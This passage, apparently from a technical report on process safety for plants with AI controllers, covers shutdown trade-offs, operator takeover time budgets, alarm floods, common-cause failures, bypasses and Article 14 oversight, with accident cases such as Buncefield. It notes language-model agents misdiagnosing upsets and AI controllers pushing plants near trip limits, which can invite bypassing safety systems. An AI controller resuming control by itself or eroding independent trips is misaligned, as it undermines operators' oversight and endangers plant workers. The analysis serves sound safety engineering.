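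The risk of shutting down and restarting a plant can outweigh the benefit of a cautious monitor. In the earlier example, the AI controller's commands caused 0.4 demands a year, and the shutdown function had a PFD of 0.0044. A monitor that stopped the plant before every such demand would prevent 0.4 × 0.0044 = 0.0018 hazardous events a year. If each shutdown and restart had an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally serious accident, 18 needless shutdowns a year would cancel that benefit. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, two would cancel it. The minute-by-minute monitor described earlier, with its 0.1% false-positive rate, would cause over 500 needless shutdowns a year.

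The rule also treats doubt about the controller as doubt about the plant. If the pressure is normal, the trip works and a fallback is ready, doubt about the controller is a reason to replace it with the fallback. If nobody can tell whether the reactor is still within its limits, the rule is right and the unit should trip.

### High-pressure polyethylene

Many low-density polyethylene reactors run above 2,000 bar, and if the mixture overheats, the ethylene can decompose explosively. In *Process Plant Optimization Using AI*, automation engineer Gary Rathwell recalls such a unit from around 1980. If its model-based control failed, operators could not react fast enough to prevent a release that could break windows a mile away. But he judged that shutdown interlocks or a "Kill Switch" would probably destroy the compressor house and kill everyone inside. The unit instead used automatic sequences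 that recognised its current state and ramped down, held or resumed circulation.

This is one engineer's recollection, and he doesn't name the plant or explain how a trip would destroy the building. He tells the story in *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* to argue against government regulation of AI in plants, after noting that some AI leaders want a "kill switch" in every system.

Cornelissen, Clymans and Lammens (2020), in *Rapid depressurization of a reactor system*, an ExxonMobil patent, say that designers may require the pressure in these reactors to fall below 1,000 bar within twelve seconds during a shutdown. Fang, Ai and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Safety Integrity of LDPE Tubular Reactor*, say that the reactors need emergency relief valves. Mahalingam and Ghodasara, engineers at Saudi Aramco, warn that a valve that fails to open or close on demand may lead to catastrophic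 failure.

According to the patent, a crude stop could also be dangerous, because a relief valve near the reactor inlet can reverse the flow and leave a hot, stagnant zone where decomposition is already most likely. In the patent's preferred sequence, the main outlet valve and two relief valves open together. Once sensors confirm that the relief valves are open, the outlet valve partly or fully closes. The main compressor may stop at any point, and the feed valves close once the pressure falls to about 1,500 bar.

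Rathwell's account and the patent may both be right, because they deal with different events. If the plant loses its controller but the reaction is still stable, a staged ramp-down may be safest. Once decomposition has begun, the plant must depressurize within seconds. Neither response needs a learned model. The evidence supports designing the sequence of a fast shutdown in advance, not omitting the fast shutdown.

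### Fewer demands, not a weaker trip

Raising the limit, adding a delay or bypassing a transmitter may reduce the number of trips and dangerous restarts, but it can also make a necessary trip happen too late or not at all. In the 120-second example, raising the limit from 3,000 to 3,100 kPa would delay the trip by 20 seconds and leave only 4 of the 24 spare seconds. The CSB's digest says staff must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown.

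It is safer to reduce spurious trips by voting, which requires more than one detector to agree before a trip, and to prevent real demands for a shutdown by acting earlier. *High-pressure polymerization process of ethylenically unsaturated monomers* (Gonioukh, Herrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes groups of gas detectors around a polyethylene line. When two detectors in a group measure gas above a threshold, for example a fifth of the lowest explosive concentration, the plant releases its pressure automatically.

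*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could prevent shutdowns of a simulated acetone plant by acting earlier. The agents could not bypass the plant's 11 safety functions. Without agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant, at an assumed total cost of $399,000, or about $22,000 per stop. With three of the four models tested, agents whose actions had to pass a check in a simulator reduced the stops to between 5 and 8. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action among those evaluated would have prevented a stop, so a protective trip was the right outcome. These figures may not apply to a real plant, because the benchmark counts failed calculations as stops and the simulator used for the check matched the simulated plant exactly.

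### Matching the response to the doubt

The right response depends on what is in doubt and how quickly it could become dangerous:

| What is in doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI controller's signal drops out for a few seconds | Hold the last output briefly, then use the fallback |
| Inputs are outside the operating envelope, but the plant is steady | Fallback |
| The fallback works but cannot hold the current production rate | Ramp down to a rate it can hold |
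| No fallback is available, but the plant is within limits and the SIS works | Ramp down to a stop by a fixed sequence |
| A trip limit is reached, or nobody can tell whether the unit is within limits | Trip the unit |
| Detectors confirm a gas leak or fire | Emergency shutdown and, where designed, depressurising |

Processes that look similar may need different emergency responses. Hydrocrackers and hydrotreaters both treat oil with hydrogen, but according to Digital Refining, only hydrocrackers need automatic depressurising against a runaway reaction. A runaway in a hydrocracker can quickly break the outlet pipe. For hydrotreaters, alarms and a manual control are adequate.

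No trip in this table should depend on the AI controller. A stop command sent to the controller may fail for the same reason the controller has become dangerous, for example because its computer has frozen or it has misread the state of the plant. The language models in Alhazmi's runs could choose an orderly shutdown, but no run ended that way, even though three tripped.

The solenoid should therefore release the valve's air directly, so that the valve closes even if the AI controller commands it to open. For motors, HSE likewise recommends that the trip signal act directly on the final contactor, the switch that supplies the motor with power. The SIS should also signal the trip to the control system, because a controller that is still operating as if the feed were on may open other valves to compensate. But the trip has to work even if that signal never arrives.

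### Before restart

In 2008 a pesticide unit in West Virginia restarted after a control system upgrade. According to the CSB's digest, the company had not applied its usual pre-startup safety review to the new controls, tested and calibrated the equipment, or adequately trained the operators. A runaway reaction burst a vessel and killed two people. Restarting a plant with a hastily retrained AI controller would repeat several of these mistakes.

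Before a plant with an AI controller restarts, the following should be true:

- Staff know why the plant tripped. If they don't, they must at least rule out continuing danger and leave the AI controller off.
- The equipment is sound and its contents are where the procedure assumes. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a power cut after which oil cooled and began to solidify in the pipes, so that operators could not inject steam by the normal route. After a decomposition, Mahalingam and Ghodasara want a check of the reactor's mechanical integrity.
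- The SIS is ready. Staff have removed any bypasses, checked how long each valve took to close, and reset the trip by hand.
- The AI controller has passed a replay of the upset, and all its other tests if engineers have retrained it.

Even then, the AI controller should usually stay off until the plant is back inside its operating envelope. CSB (2005) notes that operators run many automatic systems manually during startup, so records of normal operation may contain few examples of startup for a model to learn from. When the controller does take over, the transfer should be bumpless. Otherwise, a model that kept calculating during the shutdown may open a valve fully as soon as it regains control.

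## How operators can intervene, and when they cannot

After a trip, the AI controller stays off until an operator in the control room switches it back on. The operator can also take control away from it while the plant is running. The operator can do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the plant they affect and how much the operator has to understand first.

### From watching to the emergency button

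Supervision means watching the AI controller for the whole shift without changing anything. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which at Yokkaichi included valve movements that experienced staff had never thought of.

An override replaces or limits one command. Typing a cap on a column's steam setpoint takes seconds, but the operator has to foresee how the AI controller will react, because the controller still sets everything else. If the operator caps the steam because the boilers are short, the controller may open another valve to make up for it. If the controller was never trained with a capped setpoint, the cap also puts it outside its operating envelope. The controller should receive the cap as an input, and engineers should test it with a cap beforehand.

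In manual mode, a control loop stops calculating and the operator moves its valve directly. The operator must know the valve's present position and how quickly the vessel responds. Switching takes seconds, but someone then has to keep adjusting the valve. At Yokkaichi, this happens about every 15 minutes. The AI controller must stop writing to that loop. If the controller still runs other valves on the same column, switching it off altogether is often simpler.

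A single command to leave AI mode ends the AI controller's control of every valve and setpoint at once, though the plant may take hours to settle. The operator must know what takes over and which values it starts from. The AI controller may keep calculating for comparison, as in shadow running, but its commands no longer reach the plant.

The emergency-shutdown button requires the least understanding from the operator, who needs to know that the plant is in danger and roughly what the stop will do to neighbouring units. Pressing the button takes a second or two, and the rest of the shutdown time is the plant's response. The button should act through the safety instrumented system (SIS), and the AI controller's commands should stay disconnected until someone resets the trip and deliberately switches the controller back on.

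An AI controller that an operator has switched off should stay off until someone switches it back on, just as a trip normally stays in force until someone resets it. The readings may return to normal because of what the operator is doing, so normal readings alone should not restart the controller. The operator may also know something that the sensors don't detect, such as that a technician is working on the valve. If the controller resumed by itself, it and the operator would both be adjusting the same valve, each correcting the other's changes.

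The automatic handback described earlier is therefore acceptable only if no person has taken charge. Once someone has, only a person should return control to the AI controller, using a switch that the controller cannot operate.

### Two time budgets

An intervention works only if the plant responds before the process safety time runs out. The following two cases use assumed figures, except for the reactor's normal pressure.

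In the first case, a storage tank's outlet becomes blocked when the level is 220 cm. The level rises by 1 cm a minute, an alarm sounds at 240 cm, and the tank overflows at 300 cm. In the second case, the condenser fails and the reactor pressure climbs from 2,700 kPa at 5 kPa per second, as in the earlier trip example. An alarm sounds at 2,850 kPa, and the vessel may rupture at 3,300 kPa.

| Step | Tank | Reactor |
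|---|---|---|
| Deviation reaches the alarm limit | 20 min | 30 s |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 min | 10 s |
| Operator finds the cause | 10 min | 60 s |
| Operator acts | 2 min | 5 s |
| Plant responds | 2 min | 33 s |
| Total | 35 min | 138 s |
| Process safety time | 80 min | 120 s |

The tank level stops at 255 cm with 45 minutes to spare. If the inlet valve fails to close, the operator can send a colleague to close a hand valve, which might take 20 minutes, and the tank still won't overflow.

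In the reactor, an operator can prevent the rupture by pressing the button within 57 seconds of the alarm. A well-drilled operator might manage this, but one who takes even a minute to diagnose the problem will act 18 seconds too late. The automatic trip starts at a higher pressure but needs no diagnosis, so it stops the pressure rise in time, at 96 seconds. If the AI controller has raised production and the pressure climbs at 10 kPa per second, the operator has only 12 seconds to press the button.

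In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) accepts manual shutdown where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says a plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### When an operator counts as a protection layer

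HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular review, may reduce this to one in a hundred at best. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023), which models the risks of people working with AI control, also uses a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm.

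The one-in-ten figure comes with conditions. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the certification company, requires that

- there are ample signs that the plant needs to shut down,
- the operator has had training in the proper response,
- the operator has more than 20 minutes to carry it out, and
- somebody is always monitoring the process, with relief during breaks.

The tank easily meets the time condition, since the operator has 58 minutes after the alarm to command the valve, but the reactor falls far short of it.

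HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve as one chain. If the company claims that this chain reduces the risk by more than a factor of 10, the whole chain, including the operator, counts as a safety-instrumented system, and IEC 61511 applies. HSE says the alarm in such a chain should be separate from the process control system, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. The written response should be simple, obvious and always the same, and the company should state and verify the operator's workload.

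*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* requires an alarm to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Independence is the hardest of these to achieve when an AI controller causes the upset. Like the action check, the alarm needs hardware separate from the controller's. A company may claim only one protection layer inside the control system for such an event, and an alarm there would probably use it up, leaving none for the action check. If two alarms rely on the same operator, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied to get 1%, because a person who has misunderstood the first alarm may well misunderstand the second.

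Suppose the tank's outlet blocks once in five years. If the operator fails one time in ten, the tank overflows once in 50 years. That may be tolerable for water but hardly for petrol. An independent high-level trip with a PFD of 0.0044 would reduce the frequency to about once in 11,000 years.

### Why the backup loses practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about the process plants of the early 1980s, argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator to watch the automation and do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

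Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. The skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than ordinary control.

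The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. In Bainbridge's time, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an AI controller at a minute's notice has had no such preparation.

Monitoring is no easier for operators. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which is difficult if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

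Yokkaichi illustrates the skill problem. Operators there used to adjust valves every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so four years of AI control have spared them about 140,000 adjustments. Operators hired since then may never have made one, although the plant could need them to if it returned to conventional operation.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach how the process behaves, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. She also mentions a plant where managers had to attend the night shift because the operators otherwise switched to manual control, which kept their skills in practice.

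The usual response is more training and more procedures, but Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problem they are supposed to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed one case: companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

### Experiments on taking over and on trusting advice

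*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 laboratory experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. By that measure, even an advisory system that recommends a setpoint is in the range where losses are most likely, although a person still makes the change.

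Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 24 people on a simulated process with a program that diagnosed faults and sometimes gave false advice. Participants checked too little of the information needed to verify the advice, and those who followed a false recommendation had checked especially poorly. Participants whose training had included rare failures of the program checked more, though still not always enough.

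Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if trainers stage the failures on a simulator, not on the working plant. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

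These experiments are short, so they can't measure what years of AI control do to a shift team. In the more recent *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 industry uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. They listed over-reliance and loss of skill among the potential risks but didn't measure these effects. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn, and most of the uses were not process control.

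An AI controller can be worth installing even if it leaves operators less skilled at taking over. Suppose operators used to take over ten times a year and fail once in ten. With the AI controller, they take over once a year but fail three times in ten because they are out of practice. Failed takeovers fall from 1 to 0.3 a year. But a risk analysis that still used the old one-in-ten failure rate would predict 0.1 a year, a third of the true figure. A company that installs an AI controller should therefore retest its operators' takeover performance on a simulator after a year or two.

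### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the cracking unit back under control. One column's outlet valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in the column. The liquid overflowed into the flare system and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

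HSE's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. It found that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have made it easier to find the valve that was shut.

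IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives these targets for a large plant with a central control room:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate per operator console | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Highest rate | No more than 10 in any 10 minutes |
| Time in alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Split of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

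An alarm flood begins when the rate passes ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The target for the average alarm rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood threshold.

The figures come from the 2016 American standard ISA-18.2, the related IEC standard and the third edition of EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the current standards, including IEC 62682:2023, align with the guide. A company should check its targets against the new edition.

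An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The earlier monitor, with 1.4 false alarms a day, would use 1% of this allowance, while the 52 separate sensor limits, which together gave 75 a day, would use about half. A low average can still be misleading, because operators most need alarms during an upset. A feed loss that pushes the AI controller outside its operating envelope could set off the monitors on its inputs, outputs and predictions just as a flood of process alarms begins.

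HSE lists ways to limit alarm floods, such as grouping related alarms and hiding the "high" alarm when "high-high" sounds. For the AI controller, one grouped alarm might be enough, such as "AI control unreliable: switch to fallback". HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If the response is always to switch to the fallback, and the fallback can hold the plant steady, the program might as well switch automatically and tell the operator.

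### What the screen should show

HSE wants each alarm to identify the condition, the plant affected, the action required, the priority, the time and the alarm's status. An AI controller adds the question of who is in control. For the blocked tank, 15 minutes after the alarm, a useful display might read:

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Controller mode | AI off since 14:05, switched off by operator |
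| Distance to limit | Level 255 cm, 45 cm below overflow |
| Reason for alarm | Level rising 1 cm/min, outlet flow zero |
| Time left to act | 43 minutes |
| Available actions | Close inlet valve; if it stays open, send field operator to hand valve |

The 43 minutes are the 45 minutes until overflow minus the two that the inlet valve needs to take effect. The difference is more serious in the reactor, where the vessel could rupture 90 seconds after the alarm but the operator has only 57 seconds to press the button. A countdown to the limit itself would dangerously overstate the time left to act. The estimate assumes a steady rate, so the display should keep updating it and, if the rate is changing, show the shortest plausible time.

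The display should show each valve's commanded position next to the position measured by a sensor on the valve. At Milford Haven, a false position indication hid the fact that the valve was shut. If a language model explains the alarm, the screen should also show the readings behind the explanation, because a model can change from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one during an upset, as one did in Alhazmi's simulations.

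Operators used to computer displays have difficulty if the displays fail. Bainbridge relays a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to dedicated instruments and use software to display the detail. This would also help if a control system fault disabled both the AI controller and its screen.

### Alarms before the alarm

Some suppliers now offer programs that forecast alarms. In April 2026, Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant, which uses plant data and language models to warn operators of developing problems. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, the predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded. This is Honeywell's own figure, and the report gives no rate of false or missed predictions.

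An average of 5 to 10 minutes could mean 20 minutes for slow drifts and almost none for sudden failures. Extra time would help little with the blocked tank, since its operator already has plenty. A few extra minutes would be extremely valuable in the reactor case, but the program cannot predict a condenser failure that has no earlier signs.

Suppose an operator has 12 minutes to respond after an ordinary alarm, which is too short for exida's 20-minute condition. A prediction nine minutes before the alarm would give the operator 21 minutes, but only for the events the program predicts. If it predicts seven events in ten, the operator still has only 12 minutes for the other three. The company therefore shouldn't claim any extra risk reduction from the program, or remove an ordinary alarm because of it, until it has counted the program's misses at its own plant. The program may still be useful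 as an extra source of advice, provided its false predictions don't take up too much of the operators' attention.

### When the control room is onshore

Aker BP is building three platforms for Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 km off Norway, and plans to start production in 2027. Operators will run the platforms from Stavanger. Two will normally be unmanned, and the company hopes to leave the third unmanned at times. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that Aker BP plans to use AI for tasks such as detecting anomalies and planning work, and eventually aims for one-button start-up. He writes that human operators should keep final authority.

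As long as the data link works, a remote operator can notice an alarm or press a button almost as quickly as one on site. Getting someone to the equipment can take much longer. A colleague on a manned site might close the tank's hand valve in 20 minutes, but reaching an unmanned platform by helicopter could take hours, and the tank would overflow first. A company that moves its control room onshore should therefore review every credited operator response and remove those that need a person on site.

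If the link to a remotely operated platform fails, the operator can't intervene at all, so the safety instrumented system (SIS) has to be on the platform and work without the link. A large advantage of remote operation is that an explosion on an empty platform is much less likely to kill anyone.

### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A given plant controller may or may not be classed as high-risk. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

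The article requires the AI system to halt, not the plant, so on the narrowest reading a button that froze the AI controller would comply. But frozen valves can let an unstable plant drift to a trip or worse. A button that left a reactor without a working controller would therefore defeat the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health and safety.

The phrase "similar procedure" allows a better design. Pressing the button could start a tested handover to the fallback, or a ramp-down if no fallback can hold the plant. At a high-pressure polyethylene unit, it could start the staged sequence engineers designed in advance. The operator makes one simple decision, and the equipment carries out the steps that need speed or exact order. A separate emergency-shutdown button should remain, because the operator may need to stop the plant when the AI controller is already off.

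A stop button can't provide effective oversight of events that are over before a person understands them. The article calls for oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. In the reactor case, an automatic trip has to provide the protection, and the operator oversees the AI controller by deciding beforehand when it may run and at what production rate.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to overlook, but operators without it may have to phone for permission, as the Yokkaichi operators did. In the reactor example, that call could use up all 57 seconds.

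## Does a separate shutdown system make an unproven controller acceptable?

When an operator has less than a minute to act, the automatic trip has to protect the plant. Companies that install AI controllers often go further and argue that nobody needs to prove the controller safe, because an independent SIS will stop the plant if the controller fails. The ENEOS manager at Yokkaichi made this kind of argument when he said the model was never the only safety barrier.

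The argument is attractive because a technician can test a shutdown valve in a day, while it would take decades of operation to show that a learned controller rarely fails. Plants have also never demanded such proof from ordinary control software. But the argument depends on five premises:

- A safety function covers every hazard the controller can cause.
- Demands stay as rare as the designers assumed.
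- The SIS does not fail for the same reason as the controller.
- The trip brings the plant to a safe state in time.
- Nobody disables the SIS.

A controller that runs the plant nearer its limits can increase the number of demands on the shutdown system, and one that raises production can leave that system too little time to act, as the earlier calculations showed. The premises about coverage, independence and disabling are harder to check.

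### How a hazard study finds dangers

Companies usually use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to decide which safety functions a plant needs. As Lundteigen describes it, a team of specialists divides the plant into sections called nodes. For each node, the team combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For "more pressure" in a separator vessel, one cause is an outlet valve that closes by mistake, and the consequence is an explosion. The team notes the existing protection, here a relief valve and a function that closes the inlet, and decides whether the vessel needs more protection.

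A HAZOP mostly considers one deviation at a time, because there are too many combinations to study. Lundteigen's example has four parameters and seven guidewords, which give 28 deviations per node, or 560 for a plant with 20 nodes. Discussing each one for five minutes would take the team about 47 hours. At the same pace, the 156,520 possible pairs would take about 13,000 hours. Many of the pairs would be meaningless, but the rest would still be far too many to study.

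This shortcut is reasonable for ordinary control loops, since each loop moves one valve and two unrelated loops seldom fail at the same moment. But one error in an AI controller that moves ten valves can shift all ten at once, while each stays within its permitted range. Koelemij warns of sequences of actions that are acceptable in isolation but unsafe in combination. Lundteigen also warns that a study that divides equipment into very small parts may miss how the parts interact. The team should therefore also study, as a single unit, everything the AI controller can move.

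Many companies may not be doing this yet. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the oil company Equinor, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that companies typically introduce AI with a strong focus on information security and civil rights, but limited systematic focus on major accidents. They don't say how many companies they looked at, so this is best read as an informed impression from inside the industry.

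### Trips act on conditions, whatever the cause

One could reply that the list of causes doesn't need to be complete, because a pressure trip closes the feed valve at 3,000 kPa whether the pressure rose because of a blocked pipe, a careless operator or a neural network. Koelemij likewise argues that the process responds to its physical and chemical state, not to whatever started the disturbance. In Alhazmi's simulations, the level interlock stopped the plant even when the wrong liquid level had an unusual cause, a language model's misdiagnosis.

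We think this reply is correct for hazards that show up as high pressure, high temperature or a wrong level. It fails when a plant becomes dangerous without crossing any trip limit.

The batch reactor from the discussion of safe states usually holds 500 kg of unreacted feed at 120 °C. A cooling failure would then heat it by 50 °C, to just below the 175 °C at which the contents decompose. An AI controller might add feed slightly faster and run the reactor at 110 °C to get a better product. Both changes would be within their limits, but the reaction would slow down and the unreacted feed would build up to 800 kg.

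Every reading still looks safe, and the temperature is lower than usual. If the cooling fails, the batch can heat up by 80 °C to 190 °C and decompose. The high-temperature trip closes the feed valve as designed, but this doesn't help because the 800 kg is already in the reactor. A safety function that stopped the feed at low temperature could have prevented the build-up, but only if somebody had thought of this case and chosen the right limit.

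Trips can also miss a hazard because of where the sensors are. A hot spot in a catalyst bed may form between two thermometers. Frequent temperature swings, each within limits, may eventually crack a pipe that then leaks at normal pressure. Gas detectors respond only after the gas has started to escape.

Engineers can look for such cases by changing the goal of the search methods described earlier. The program searches for the run with the most unreacted feed in which no reading reaches a trip limit, rather than for a run that reaches one. The hazard team then reviews the results. This would probably catch the batch example. But the search covers only quantities that engineers thought to measure and physics that the simulator includes, so it can't show that the list of hazards is complete.

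### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two or more devices meant to back each other up. For example, one technician may calibrate two transmitters with the same faulty gauge, or frost may block the pipe that leads to both. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a device's dangerous failures that also disable its partner. For two channels with 1oo2 voting, where either can trip the plant,

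PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The first term covers separate failures of both channels. The second covers shared failures, against which the pair is no better than a single channel. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, the results are:

| β | PFD of the pair | Share due to common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |

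Engineers commonly use β values between 1% and 10%. If the channels failed independently, adding the second one would reduce the PFD by a factor of about 170. With β at 10%, the reduction is less than tenfold, so removing a shared cause of failure may help more than adding a third channel.

### When the controller and the trip share a sensor

Sharing a sensor between the controller and the safety instrumented system (SIS) is worse than having two protective channels that can fail from the same cause, because a single sensor failure can both create the need for a shutdown and prevent the SIS from responding.

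Suppose a pressure transmitter fails by reading too low at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 380 years. This rate counts towards the channel's total of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the AI controller and the trip both use this transmitter, the controller lets the real pressure rise to correct the false reading. The trip's logic solver receives the same false reading and does nothing. Every such failure leads to overpressure unless a relief valve or something else prevents it.

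If the controller has its own transmitter, the same failure only creates a demand, and the trip fails to respond to about one demand in 228. But the two transmitters may still have some failures in common:

| Arrangement | Overpressure caused by a low reading |
|---|---|
| One shared transmitter | Once in 380 years |
| Separate transmitters, β = 5% | Once in about 7,000 years |
| Separate transmitters, no common causes | Once in about 87,000 years |

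The trip's PFD is 0.0044 in both the first and last rows because it does not depend on what else uses the transmitter. An audit that checked only the PFD would miss that the transmitter is shared. The table also shows that a second transmitter gives only part of the benefit if both are the same model on the same pipe connection.

Besides sensors, HSE lists power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel as things that two systems can share. Where systems share any of these, HSE wants the company to define how it keeps the systems independent. It suggests measures such as physical separation and different technologies for different protective systems.

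A runtime monitor can also fail along with the AI controller if both rely on the same data. If a shared transmitter reads 100 kPa too low, the decision module that checks the controller's actions starts every prediction 100 kPa too low and may approve an action it should block. The operator may take the agreement between controller and monitor as confirmation, although they agree only because both use the same wrong reading. This can happen even with separate sensors if both programs read from one database that has stopped updating. A monitor adds protection against bad data only if it uses a different measurement, such as a reading from a second transmitter or a balance of the flows in and out.

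### Buncefield

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two separate devices to prevent a tank from overfilling, and both failed on the same night. *Buncefield* is the official account by the Competent Authority, the two regulators that jointly investigated the accident.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, and the reading on the control room screen stopped rising. The supervisors relied on the gauge's three alarms to know when to act, but all three depended on that reading, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it didn't work either.

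The tank overflowed at 05:37, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

Comparing the level reading with the inflow could have revealed that the gauge was stuck. Petrol was arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so if nothing was leaving the tank, its level should have risen by 9% of capacity every hour, but the reading stayed flat for two and a half hours. The supervisors had no independent flow reading for this pipeline, and they did not know that the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data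 disagreed, but the site had not upgraded.

The high-level switch failed because a padlock was missing. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, and the padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they didn't fit it. After a test, the lever either stayed in a position that disabled the switch or could fall into it, so a periodic test meant to find hidden failures created one.

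The gauge and the switch were separate instruments, but they shared a contractor and a site management that did not track faults properly, so they were less independent than a wiring diagram would have suggested. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and nobody had entered this in the defect log. The Competent Authority notes that each device's unreliability increased the dependence on the other, and that management never examined the two together. It also found that the on-screen emergency stop button had never been connected, and that some supervisors didn't know this.

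Five companies were convicted, and the courts ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

No AI was involved at Buncefield, but an AI controller filling Tank 912 from the same gauge would have received the same flat reading. A company that accepted the controller because of the high-level switch would have been wrong, even though the switch was separate and periodically tested.

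### Bypasses

Staff sometimes switch off a safety function to repair a transmitter, start up a unit whose readings are not yet normal, or avoid spurious trips. Even a short bypass can reduce protection more than hardware failures do. A PFD of 0.0044 corresponds to about 38 hours a year without protection. If staff bypass the function for a week while running the plant as usual, that adds 168 hours. The average PFD for the year rises to 0.024, more than five times as high, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

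At Buncefield the gaps were much longer. Staff at the site knew by the first week of April 2004 that the earlier switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

Lundteigen says that when a safety function is out of service, the company must compensate with other measures and keep monitoring them. If the plant has an unproven AI controller, it would be sensible to switch the controller off, or confine it to a narrower range, until the function is back. If the plant trusts the controller because of the SIS, that reason no longer applies during a bypass.

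An AI controller may also give staff a motive to bypass the shutdown system. If the controller runs close to the limits and trips the plant every month, managers will be under pressure to raise the trip limit or add a delay. If trips become more frequent, they should restrict the controller instead.

### Triton

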